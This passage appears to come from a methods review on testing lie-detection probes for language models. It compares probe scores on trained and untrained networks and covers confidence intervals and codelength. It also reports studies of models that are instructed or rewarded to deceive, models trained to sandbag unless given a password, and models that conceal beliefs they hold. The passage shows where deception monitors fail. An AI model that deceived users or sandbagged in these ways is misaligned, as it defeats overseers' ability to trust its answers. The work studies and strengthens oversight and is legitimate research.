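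In their scenarios, an AI assistant knows something damaging, such as a data breach, and a user asks a related question. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters wrote a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt. The researchers usually elicited the deceptive replies by adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." The rest were spontaneous lies, written without such an instruction. They made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive test replies for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger.

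The researchers then measured how often the probe scored a deceptive reply higher than the truthful reply to the same prompt. For prompted lies, the figure was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, it was 0.61 on the smaller model and 0.72 on the larger one when the probe was trained on the model's own replies. When the probe was trained on replies written in advance by people or other models, the figures were 0.54 and 0.53. At the threshold in use, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's.

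The overall AUROC hides this weakness. An AUROC over two kinds of lie is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is. On the larger model, a probe that ranked every prompted lie correctly and guessed on the spontaneous ones would score

(2,806/2,928) × 1 + (122/2,928) × 0.5 ≈ 0.98,

which is the figure that Hollinsworth and colleagues report for all the lies together.

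The probe probably didn't detect the prompted lies from the words of the instruction. The instruction was present only while the model wrote its reply, and the probe apparently processed that reply after the original prompt, without the instruction. But an instruction can change how a model writes. Deceptive replies from the larger model averaged 242 tokens, compared with 291 for truthful ones. In the six example pairs the paper prints from this dataset, three of the deceptive replies contain stage directions, such as a nervous smile or a hushed tone, and none of the truthful ones do. A random network would preserve cues like length and stage directions.

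Another explanation, from Hollinsworth and colleagues, is that spontaneous lies are subtler. The model often misled by omission or euphemism, and some of its misleading replies disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful ones. In one example, both replies reveal that explosives passed through a checkpoint undetected, and the probe scores both at 0.09. The results for probes trained on replies written in advance support this explanation, because those probes showed the same gap even though they had no chance to learn the style that these instructions produce.

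Labelling errors could also contribute, because a language model decided which replies were deceptive. If half of the replies labelled as spontaneous lies were really honest, even a perfect lie detector would score only about 0.75 on them. Running the same comparison on a random network would help separate these explanations. If a probe on that network also ranked the prompted lies well, the style of the replies would be enough to explain much of the trained model's score.

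### From one dataset to another

Transfer tests show a similar contrast. One independent test ran five open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters on the transcripts that Apollo Research released, which cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. For each model, it trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. When the probes were tested on a different dataset, the average over 30 tests was 0.468.

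Five low scores pull that average down. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on the five models, which means they usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Without these five tests, the average is 0.52. A probe that had only memorised words absent from the new dataset should score near 0.5. Scores far below that suggest some feature occurs in both datasets but goes with deception in one and honesty in the other. Format is one candidate, since the role-playing replies are free dialogue and the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions.

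The small models didn't write any of these replies, so the probes couldn't have detected the models' own intention to deceive. Yet the AUROC within the sandbagging dataset was at least 0.99 on every model, including the one with 1 billion parameters. The models may have represented the deception that the text describes, but a simple cue in the prompts or answers would explain the result equally well.

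The poor transfer could have other causes. Larger models may represent deception in a more general way, and a probe might transfer better if each model had written its own replies. The test therefore doesn't contradict the high scores that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because probes on larger models also transfer poorly between some kinds of lie. The probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on lies told under instruction but only 0.67 on new kinds. On Llama-3.3-70B, the smallest drop (0.18) was for a game in which some system prompts also contain an instruction to lie. The largest drop (0.49) was for a multiple-choice test where nobody asked for a lie and the reply was a single letter. Without the instruction or the original style of reply, the probe did no better than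 chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar range of scores using the standard honest and deceptive instructions on Gemma-2-9B. The probe scored 0.984 on the same game but 0.374 on questions where the model's role, such as company spokesperson, pressured it to deny a known fact. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised the second score to 0.697. They take this as evidence that there are several kinds of deception and each needs its own probe. That may be right, but a probe that detects kinds of instruction would also do better when its training prompts resemble the test.

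### Taking the label out of the text

An obvious remedy is to withhold the system prompt from the probe, but this is hard to do completely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* excluded the prompt from its text features but ran each transcript through the model with the prompt in place. The activations at the reply tokens could therefore still carry traces of the instruction, and the paper acknowledges that its probes may partly depend on those traces.

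To withhold the prompt fully, a researcher has to delete it before running the network. On a trained model, a lower probe score would then be ambiguous, because the model would no longer be in the situation in which it lied. A random network doesn't lie with or without the prompt, so the drop in the probe's score shows how much the words of the prompt contribute.

Another approach is to put honest and deceptive replies after the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* began with a dataset in which true answers followed "You are a helpful assistant" and false ones followed prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," so the prompt alone predicted every label. When both answers were put after the same persona prompt, many of the eight earlier probes tested failed. Role-play also makes it unclear whose beliefs count, so not every failure shows that a probe had relied on the prompt.

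When true and false answers share a prompt, a probe on a random network can't use the instruction to separate them, because the prompt affects both classes equally. The answers themselves still differ. In the printed example about whether the Moon landing was staged, the true answer cites "expert consensus" and the false one begins with "It's obvious". A probe on an untrained network could therefore still score well above 0.5, so the baseline is still needed, and a shared prompt makes it more informative.

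Matching the replies as well takes more work. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examined a dataset in which users state a harmful purpose and ask whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question. Of the 139 lies by Llama, 125 are denials of knowledge. According to the counts in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies are denials. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of

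(1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000) / 2 ≈ 0.916

without any activations. Testing the probe only on denials removes this cue, at the cost of discarding almost nine-tenths of the data.

When researchers have trained a model to lie, they can also keep the text fixed and change the network. *The Geometry of Lies* runs each transcript through both the lying model and the base model it was trained from. If a probe separates lies from honest replies only in the lying model, the wording can't be the reason. This comparison is stricter than one with random weights, because the base model's activations also reflect what the text means. It doesn't work for ordinary models that lie in response to a prompt, since they have no separate honest version.

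Finally, researchers can hold out whole wordings and scenario types for testing. A random split is not enough if the same few instructions occur on both sides. The main experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* split the conversations at random, so the same prompt configurations may occur in both the training and test data. For lie detection, the test should also include scenarios in which the model lies without being instructed to, with a separate score for those lies.

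Testing on instruction wordings held out of training makes the test harder for the trained model, but it also makes the random baseline easier to beat, because its score falls to about 0.5 when the instruction words change. Beating the random baseline on held-out scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying, unless the probe also beats one trained only on the model's word embeddings.

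## How to measure the gap and how large it must be

A researcher who has scored a probe on a trained model and on an untrained one can compare the scores in two ways. The simpler is to subtract them:

raw gap = trained − floor.

The other is to ask what share of the remaining error the trained model removes:

share = (trained − floor) / (1 − floor).

The AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, so 1 − floor is the share that the probe on the untrained network ranks incorrectly. Dividing the raw gap by 1 − floor gives the gap as a percentage of those errors. If the trained model scores 0.99 over a floor of 0.98, the raw gap is only 0.01, but the percentage is 0.01/0.02, or 50%. If it scores 0.96 over a floor of 0.50, the raw gap is 0.46 and the percentage is 0.46/0.50, or 92%.

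The raw gap shrinks near the top of the scale even when the trained model adds the same information. Suppose the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the wording separates them by d₁ standard deviations. If the trained model adds an independent signal that separates them by d₂, the best combination separates them by √(d₁² + d₂²). The table shows what happens when a signal with d₂ = 1.55 is added to four floors.

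| Floor | Score with the added signal | Raw gap | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 54% |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% |

The raw gap in the first row is 36 times the one in the last, while the share changes much less, so the share is a better guide when floors differ. But when the floor is high, a small error in it changes the share a lot. If the true floor in the last row were 0.97, the share would be 67%, and if it were 0.99, the share would be zero. A paper should always report the two scores themselves, because neither measure can replace them.

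### Floors below 0.5

An untrained network can score below 0.5, for example because of how the researcher split a balanced dataset. The researcher should then set the floor to 0.5, because guessing already achieves that score. In the Pythia experiment, where the AUROC rose from 0.383 to 0.831, this correction reduces the share from 73% to 66%.

It is better to average the AUROC over several random networks first, then raise the average to 0.5 if it falls below that. With 100 test examples per class, a useless probe's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Raising each low score to 0.5 separately would lift the average floor to about 0.516, even if every probe were useless.

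Reblitz-Richardson scores the word classifier for the compositional moral sentences as max(a, 1 − a), where a is its accuracy, so 30% would count as 70%. This measures how well the words separate the two groups in either direction. It gives a stricter floor, but a real detector might not be able to reach it, because nobody can tell whether to flip the answers without seeing the test labels.

A score close to 0 has a different cause from one slightly below 0.5. The early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested on negated statements had learned a strong cue that predicted the opposite label in the new data. If an untrained network scores near 0 in a transfer test, 0.5 is still the right floor, since the same cue would lower the trained model's score too. But the researcher should also report the untrained network's actual score, because it measures how much the wording contributes.

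### Treating both networks alike

The two probes need the same training and test items, and they should be of the same type. The researcher should also search the same layers and the same range of penalties for each network, though the best layer and penalty may differ between the networks.

Researchers must choose each model's layer on validation data separate from the test set. If 32 layers all carried no signal and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.58 on a test set with 100 examples per class. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors. Subtracting one model's score from the other doesn't cancel this inflation, because chance can raise an untrained model's score near 0.5 more than a trained model's score near 1.0. Choosing both layers on the test set therefore makes the gap look too small, while choosing only the trained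 model's layer that way makes it look too large.

Researchers should then repeat the comparison on transfer data, where choosing a layer is harder. In the experiment by Poulis and colleagues, validation data in the same form as the training data couldn't have distinguished the layers that handled negation from those that got it backwards. A second validation set, built differently from both the training data and the final test, would help. Researchers should use it to choose the layer for the untrained network as well as the trained one.

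### How much of the gap could be chance

Suppose a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels. If a researcher ranks all N test items by score, the n₁ lies occupy a random set of ranks among the n₂ honest replies. The AUROC depends only on R, the sum of the lies' ranks:

AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₂).

A single rank drawn at random has a variance of (N² − 1)/12. The sum of n₁ ranks drawn without replacement has a variance of n₁n₂(N + 1)/12. Dividing by (n₁n₂)² and taking the square root gives the standard error of the AUROC, the same formula as for the statements about animals. With 100 examples per class, it is

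√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)) = √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.041.

A useless probe would score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the standard error, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,700 examples per class.

The error is smaller when the AUROC is near 1.0, but so are the gaps. A test set of 100 lies and 100 honest replies contains 10,000 pairs of one lie and one honest reply, and each reply belongs to 100 of them. Moving one lie from the bottom of the ranking to the top therefore raises the AUROC by 0.01. A single reply could account for the whole difference between 0.98 and 0.99.

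A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the gap directly:

1. Save the score that each of the two probes gives to every test item.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate both AUROCs on this new set and subtract.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

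Using the same draw for both networks matters because their errors are usually correlated. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.04 and the two are independent, the gap has a standard error of 0.057. If their correlation is 0.5, the gap's standard error falls to 0.04. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which examines how well models check their own answers, uses this method with 2,000 draws to compare two confidence scores. It discards any draw that contains only one class.

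When items are related, the right unit to draw is the whole group. If a dataset has a true and a false statement about each city, drawing them separately treats them as independent evidence and makes the interval too narrow. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) drew whole families of eight test queries that share a scenario. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confident models are when they deceive, reports an AUROC only if each class has at least ten responses. When the classes are very unequal in size, it draws from each class separately.

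The bootstrap fails when a probe is nearly perfect. If every lie in the test set scores above every honest reply, the same is true in every bootstrap sample, and the interval for AUROC runs from 1.0 to 1.0. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, omits bootstrap intervals for AUROC for this reason and instead reports the variation between training runs.

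The bootstrap also says nothing about how the floor would change with a different random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests for this by repeating the whole analysis on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.17 for five networks and 0.048 for twenty. A test at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least about twenty. A researcher who picks the best layer of the trained model needs to do the same for each random network.

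On the film reviews mentioned earlier, every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing, but none passed this test against 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Two probes can reach the same score even if one needed far more examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure called codelength that accounts for this difference. In their setup, Alice knows the label of every item in a dataset, while Bob has only the activations. The codelength is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels.

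Without a probe, each label in a balanced set of lies and honest replies takes one bit to send. With a probe that gives the correct label probability p, it takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, but 3.3 bits if the probe is confidently wrong and p is 0.1. The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

One solution, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision are cheap, so a simple probe gives a shorter code. The other solution, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, then they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. For K possible labels and blocks that end at items t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

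L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

For example, suppose there are 400 balanced labels. On a trained model, the probe guesses for the first 20 examples and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. On an untrained network, the probe guesses for the first 200 and then does just as well. Both probes end up equally good, but the code length is 20 + 380 × 0.152, or about 78 bits, for the trained model and 200 + 200 × 0.152, or about 230 bits, for the untrained network.

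Voita and Titov tried this on seven tasks, comparing ELMo with a copy that had random layers above ELMo's trained embeddings. The table gives the first-layer results for four of the tasks, with the online code length in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random layers | Code, trained | Code, random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |
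| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 |
| Type of name | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 |

For parts of speech, the accuracies differ by only 2.1 points, but the random network's code is 53% longer. The training set had about two million labelled words, enough for a probe on random layers to nearly catch up in accuracy, but the online code also counts the errors the probe made when it had seen fewer words. Zhang and Bowman found the same effect by cutting their training data to 1%. Measuring codelength shows it without having to choose how much data to remove.

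Accuracy did show a difference between the trained and untrained models on some tasks. The raw gap was nearly nine points for types of phrase, and even for parts of speech the trained model made 49% fewer errors. Codelength did not always favour the trained model. In the second layer, on the task about expressions that refer to the same thing, the trained model's variational code was slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3), although its online code was shorter.

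Codelength was more stable than accuracy in a related experiment with control tasks, where Voita and Titov trained the same part-of-speech probe with several random seeds. Whether ELMo's first or second layer had the higher accuracy depended on the seed, but codelength ranked the two layers in the same order every time.

No published study appears to have scored a truth or deception probe by codelength. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses codelength, but to test explanations that highlight which parts of a text a model relied on. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses description length to motivate experiments on why models come to prefer correct answers, but doesn't measure it in them. *An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured the uncertainty in a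 model's predictions at each layer, rather than the effort a probe needs to learn the labels, and found signs that the model settles on an answer earlier when telling the truth.

The online code would be easy to add to a lie-detection study because it only involves retraining the same probe on larger and larger subsets. The blocks would have to be bigger than Voita and Titov's, which started at 0.1% of the data, or less than one example in a dataset of 400. A shorter code would still not prove that the probe detects lies, because word similarity alone reduces the number of examples a probe needs.

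### Why a fixed margin fails

Reblitz-Richardson required the probe on the compositional moral sentences to beat a word classifier by at least ten percentage points. This margin guards against gaps caused by noise or by slightly better use of the same words. It is reasonable for that dataset, where the word classifier's accuracy was 0.63. With 80 test sentences, one layer's accuracy had a standard error of about 0.05, so ten points was roughly two standard errors.

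On other datasets, the same ten-point margin would require the probe to remove a different share of the word classifier's errors. The word classifier scored 0.59 on the grammar sentences, so the probe would have to remove 24% of the errors there. On the moral sentences that differ in a single word, the classifier scored 0.86, so the probe would have to remove 71%. The paper reports the probe's average accuracy on those moral sentences at step 36,000 as 0.960 in one analysis, which just meets the margin, and 0.953 in another, which just misses it.

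If the untrained model scores above 0.90, no probe can beat it by ten points, because the maximum score is 1. The untrained model already scores in this range on the dataset in which most of the lies are denials of knowledge. The margin needed also depends on sample size. With 8,000 test sentences instead of 80, the standard error would be about 0.005, and a gap far smaller than ten points would be clear evidence that the trained model adds something.

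A threshold can instead come from the scores of untrained networks. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies small networks trained to solve equations from physics. For each equation, it builds a comparison group of five untrained networks and at least 15 networks trained on other equations. A network passes on a given measure only if its score exceeds the group's 95th percentile. The paper rejects shuffled labels as a comparison because every concept it tested passed that comparison easily. For a lie detector, a similar group might include models trained on text that omits the relevant facts, if such models were available.

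This kind of threshold adapts to the dataset, but it shows only that a difference exists. In another experiment from *Dead Salmons*, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The comparison networks had the same trained embeddings but random layers above them. The paper describes the trained layers' advantage as slight, but its Z-score reached about 25 by the final layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location.

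The gap required will vary by dataset, but a single rule might work for all of them. The 95% interval for the gap, measured against the highest floor available, should exclude zero, and the probe should remove a large enough share of the remaining error for its intended use. For example, a gap of 0.05 near chance needs about 270 examples per class to be twice its standard error, assuming the correlation of 0.5 from above. Researchers should settle both requirements before they see the results. If the floor is so high that hardly any error remains, they should find a better dataset instead of accepting a smaller margin.

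### Stacking several floors

Several baselines of increasing strength can narrow down which part of training a probe's score depends on, which a single untrained baseline can't do. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) includes a good example, although its probes distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones and do not detect lies or refusals.

They scored three kinds of classifier on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from the same collection. The first used only the prompts' words. The second was a linear probe on a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The third was the same kind of probe on the aligned version of that model, which has had this further training. Both versions received identical tokens, so only the weights differed.

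The word classifier had an AUROC between 0.834 and 0.846. Across three pairs of models and four layers in each, the base models scored between 0.907 and 0.944, which is at least 0.061 above the top of the word classifier's range. The aligned models scored a further 0.026 to 0.043 above their base models. Layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B gives a typical picture:

| Classifier | AUROC | Gain over the row above | Share of remaining error removed |
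|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | | |
| Words only (top of range) | 0.846 | 0.346 | 69% |
| Base model | 0.944 | 0.098 | 64% |
| Aligned model | 0.972 | 0.028 | 50% |

The improvement from guessing to word counts shows that vocabulary alone distinguishes most of these prompts. The further improvement with the base model supports the claim that a pretrained network provides information beyond word counts, such as word order or the similarity between words. Alignment training cannot explain that improvement, because the base model has had none. It can account for at most the last improvement, from the base model to the aligned model. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the separation comes from pretraining.

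The last step is also the least certain. With 200 prompts per class, a standard approximation puts the error of a single gap of this size at about 0.015 if the two scores are independent, and lower if they are correlated. All twelve gaps were positive, but they came from only three pairs of models and the same 400 prompts. The gains also aren't separate parts of the final score, because the base model has access to the words too, and comparing the classifiers in a different order would change each one's gain.

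Whether such a comparison is possible depends on the prompts. Lee and colleagues considered a more common contrast, between harmful requests and ordinary instructions from another source. A word classifier separates those with an AUROC of 0.992, which would leave the models almost no room to improve on it.

For lie detection, the baselines should also include three steps between the word classifier and the finished model: a fully random network, a network with random layers above trained embeddings, and an early checkpoint. Scores may not rise in that order. If the word classifier beats the random network, the next baseline has to exceed the word classifier's score.

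### Queries with misleading wording

Another way to leave room above the baseline is to write test items whose wording points to the wrong answer. Choo and colleagues did this for probes that predict three things about a user's request: whether the model needs outside information, whether it has to process that information, and whether it must change anything in the world, such as by making a booking. They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using activations from four models before any output. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right.

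They compared the probes with three classifiers that used only the text. Two counted words and word fragments. The third used E5, a trained network that turns a sentence into a vector reflecting its meaning, so if a probe beats it, word similarity alone is a less likely explanation.

On the main test set of 920 requests, the probes were correct on 92.5% to 94.8%, depending on the model, and the text classifiers on 83.3% to 86.0%. The researchers then tested 220 requests with misleading wording, which the paper calls "deceptive" although no model lies in them. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model must check a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On these 220 requests, the probes scored between 58.2% and 62.3%, and the text classifiers between 35.9% and 38.6%.

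The two measures of the gap rank the two tests in opposite order. The raw gap over the best text classifier was 6.5 to 8.8 points on the main test and 19.5 to 23.6 points on the misleading requests. With a ten-point margin, all four probes would fail the first test and pass the second. The share of remaining error was higher on the main test, at 47% to 63%, than on the misleading requests, at 32% to 39%. The probes clearly use something that the text classifiers miss, but misleading words reduced the probes' accuracy by about a third.

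A similar test for a lie detector would need honest replies that sound evasive and lies that sound frank. The word classifier and the untrained network should then score at or below chance. If the trained model's score fell just as far, its earlier advantage probably came from the same cues.

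## What a gap can show about belief and about intent

Suppose a probe scores 0.95 on a trained model and 0.60 on the best of several untrained ones, and the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero. It takes four steps to conclude from this that the model is lying to its users:

1. The probe scores higher on the trained model than on any untrained one.
2. The difference comes from something the model learned.
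3. What the model learned is a belief that its statement is false.
4. The model used that belief in order to mislead.

The scores establish the first step. The second is usually justified if the researcher has accounted for differences in scale and attention. An untrained baseline helps much less with the other two, because training teaches a model many things besides facts.

### What else the model could have learned

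A probe that seems to detect belief could be detecting plausibility, as it could with the city sentences whose truth was correlated with their probability. In some datasets, it could be detecting sentiment. For example, an assistant that hides a data breach from a user tends to sound more reassuring than one that admits the bad news, so a probe that detects reassuring language might be mistaken for a lie detector.

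Language models have also learned from many stories about liars, so a model may represent a passage as a story about a liar without aiming to deceive. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, tested deception probes on prompts that resemble deception but lack the intent. Some asked for sarcasm or for "wrong answers only". Others gave the model the role of an alien or a medieval peasant, or asked it to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these replies as deceptive. An untrained baseline would not have revealed this problem, because recognising sarcasm or a rehearsal takes training, so a probe that relies on such recognition can easily outperform one on an untrained network.

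The model may also have learned which answer the task calls for. This alternative is especially hard to rule out because the answer a task calls for is usually the true one.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses the game described earlier to study this overlap. The model's prompt contains a secret digit, 0 or 1, which the model should tell allies, while giving rivals the other digit. Each prompt also sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter the model outputs doesn't reveal the answer by itself.

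Some models were told to deceive rivals, and others learned to do so through reinforcement learning. The original version of this training gave 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and took away 1 or 2 points for the opposite answers. Linear probes were then tested on recovering the secret from the final layer, just before the model answered. The table shows the probes' AUROCs on rival trials held out of training.

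| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the probe trained on allies ranked almost every rival trial backwards. The other probe recovered the truth perfectly, but a researcher who saw only the first probe's result might conclude that the model had hidden or lost it. The backwards ranking occurred because the true and prescribed answers never differ in the ally trials, a condition the paper calls perfect aliasing.

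Aliasing doesn't necessarily make a probe track the prescribed answer. The Mistral model gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, and that model's probe trained on allies mostly tracked the truth. The comparison between the two probes is also uneven, because the one trained on both kinds of user had about 700 examples and the other had about 350.

An untrained network can't resolve the ambiguity, since it changes the weights and leaves the labels as they were. On ally trials the two sets of labels are identical, so

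AUROC(s, true answer) = AUROC(s, prescribed answer)

for any scores s, whichever network they come from. If a probe scores 1.00 on the trained model and 0.70 on the untrained one, the gap is 0.30 for "truth" and also 0.30 for "prescribed answer".

The baseline could be misleading on rival trials. A random network would preserve the digit in the system prompt in much the same way for allies and rivals, so a probe trained on its ally trials might recover the secret quite well on rival trials. If that probe scored 0.90, the gap for the rewarded Gemma model would be about −0.89, and training would seem to have destroyed information that is still there. Only examples in which the true and prescribed answers differ can separate belief from intent, and those require labelled cases of deception.

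The same problem affects probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Suppose each instruction is equally common, and a model lies in a share d₁ of its replies when told to be honest and d₂ when told to deceive. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then agree in

((1 − d₁) + d₂) / 2

of the examples. With d₁ = 2% and d₂ = 90%, they agree in 94%, and only the other 6% can show which one a probe tracks. In the game, researchers can check this by looking only at rival trials with a deceptive instruction and testing whether the probe separates false answers from true ones. Two instruction wordings left enough of both to test. The AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so these probes did not consistently detect actual lying.

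Retraining the probe for each condition adds another difficulty. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another variant and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

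The untrained baseline always needs its own probe, because directions in a random network have no relation to those in the trained one. Part of any gap between the two may therefore reflect how each probe happened to fit its data. Two models fine-tuned from the same base allow a fairer comparison, since a researcher can try one fixed probe on both.

### Probes under role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested published probes for several of these stand-ins. Its main dataset has 8,916 replies from three models. The models answered about 100 questions as each of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and then answered the same questions as ordinary assistants.

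In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. In the second, the true and false answers both follow the persona prompt. Three further tests set truth against something that often accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** worked examples reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong one.
- **Persona's belief:** the prompt states that the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
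- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the right answer is in round ones and only the wrong answer complies.

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. It lists nine earlier probes because the study tested one of the eight in two versions.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
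|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements, as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
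| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, so they mostly rated the wrong answer in the requested brackets as truer. The ninth scored 0.96 but ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests. These failures resemble aliasing, since a true answer in ordinary training data is usually also what the instructions call for, and a probe can learn to detect either truth or compliance.

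The new probe's training data included yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so compliance and likelihood no longer correlated with truth. The probe's success on those tests is therefore unsurprising. Its scores on the personas are stronger evidence, because they were at least 0.90 on all three models. But the tests do not cover everything a probe could detect instead of truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three extra tests but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

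The study counts a persona's false answer as a lie because it contradicts the model's default answer. *Position* counts the medieval peasant's false answers as honest because they follow from the character's limited knowledge. Flagging the same reply as a lie could therefore be scored as a success in one study and a false alarm in the other. A higher AUROC can't show whose belief matters when a model plays a part.

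### Models trained to hold a known belief

Researchers can also approach the third step by training a model to hold a particular belief and deny it. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of such test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

A model trained to fail tests unless the prompt contains a password may have learned to give worse answers when the password is missing, without representing itself as underperforming. For three of the seven families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The best-supported family consists of models trained to treat the user as a man or as a woman while denying knowledge of the user's gender. Even so, an earlier model meant to treat users as women assumed they were men in 23% of tests.

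Many of these families use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as their base model, and a confession from a model built on it is also weak evidence that the model believes what it confesses. Llama itself falsely confessed on between 17.5% and 20% of questions about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to show, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, using seven hidden behaviours and two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They left out the 14th combination because the resulting model didn't lie consistently enough. For each behaviour, they described it in a system prompt, collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model make small edits. They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers without the prompt.

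These models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning showed the belief. In one example, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers also tested whether the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of these tasks on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

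The table compares three detectors on lies told under a prompt and on lies by the 13 models, using medians for balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
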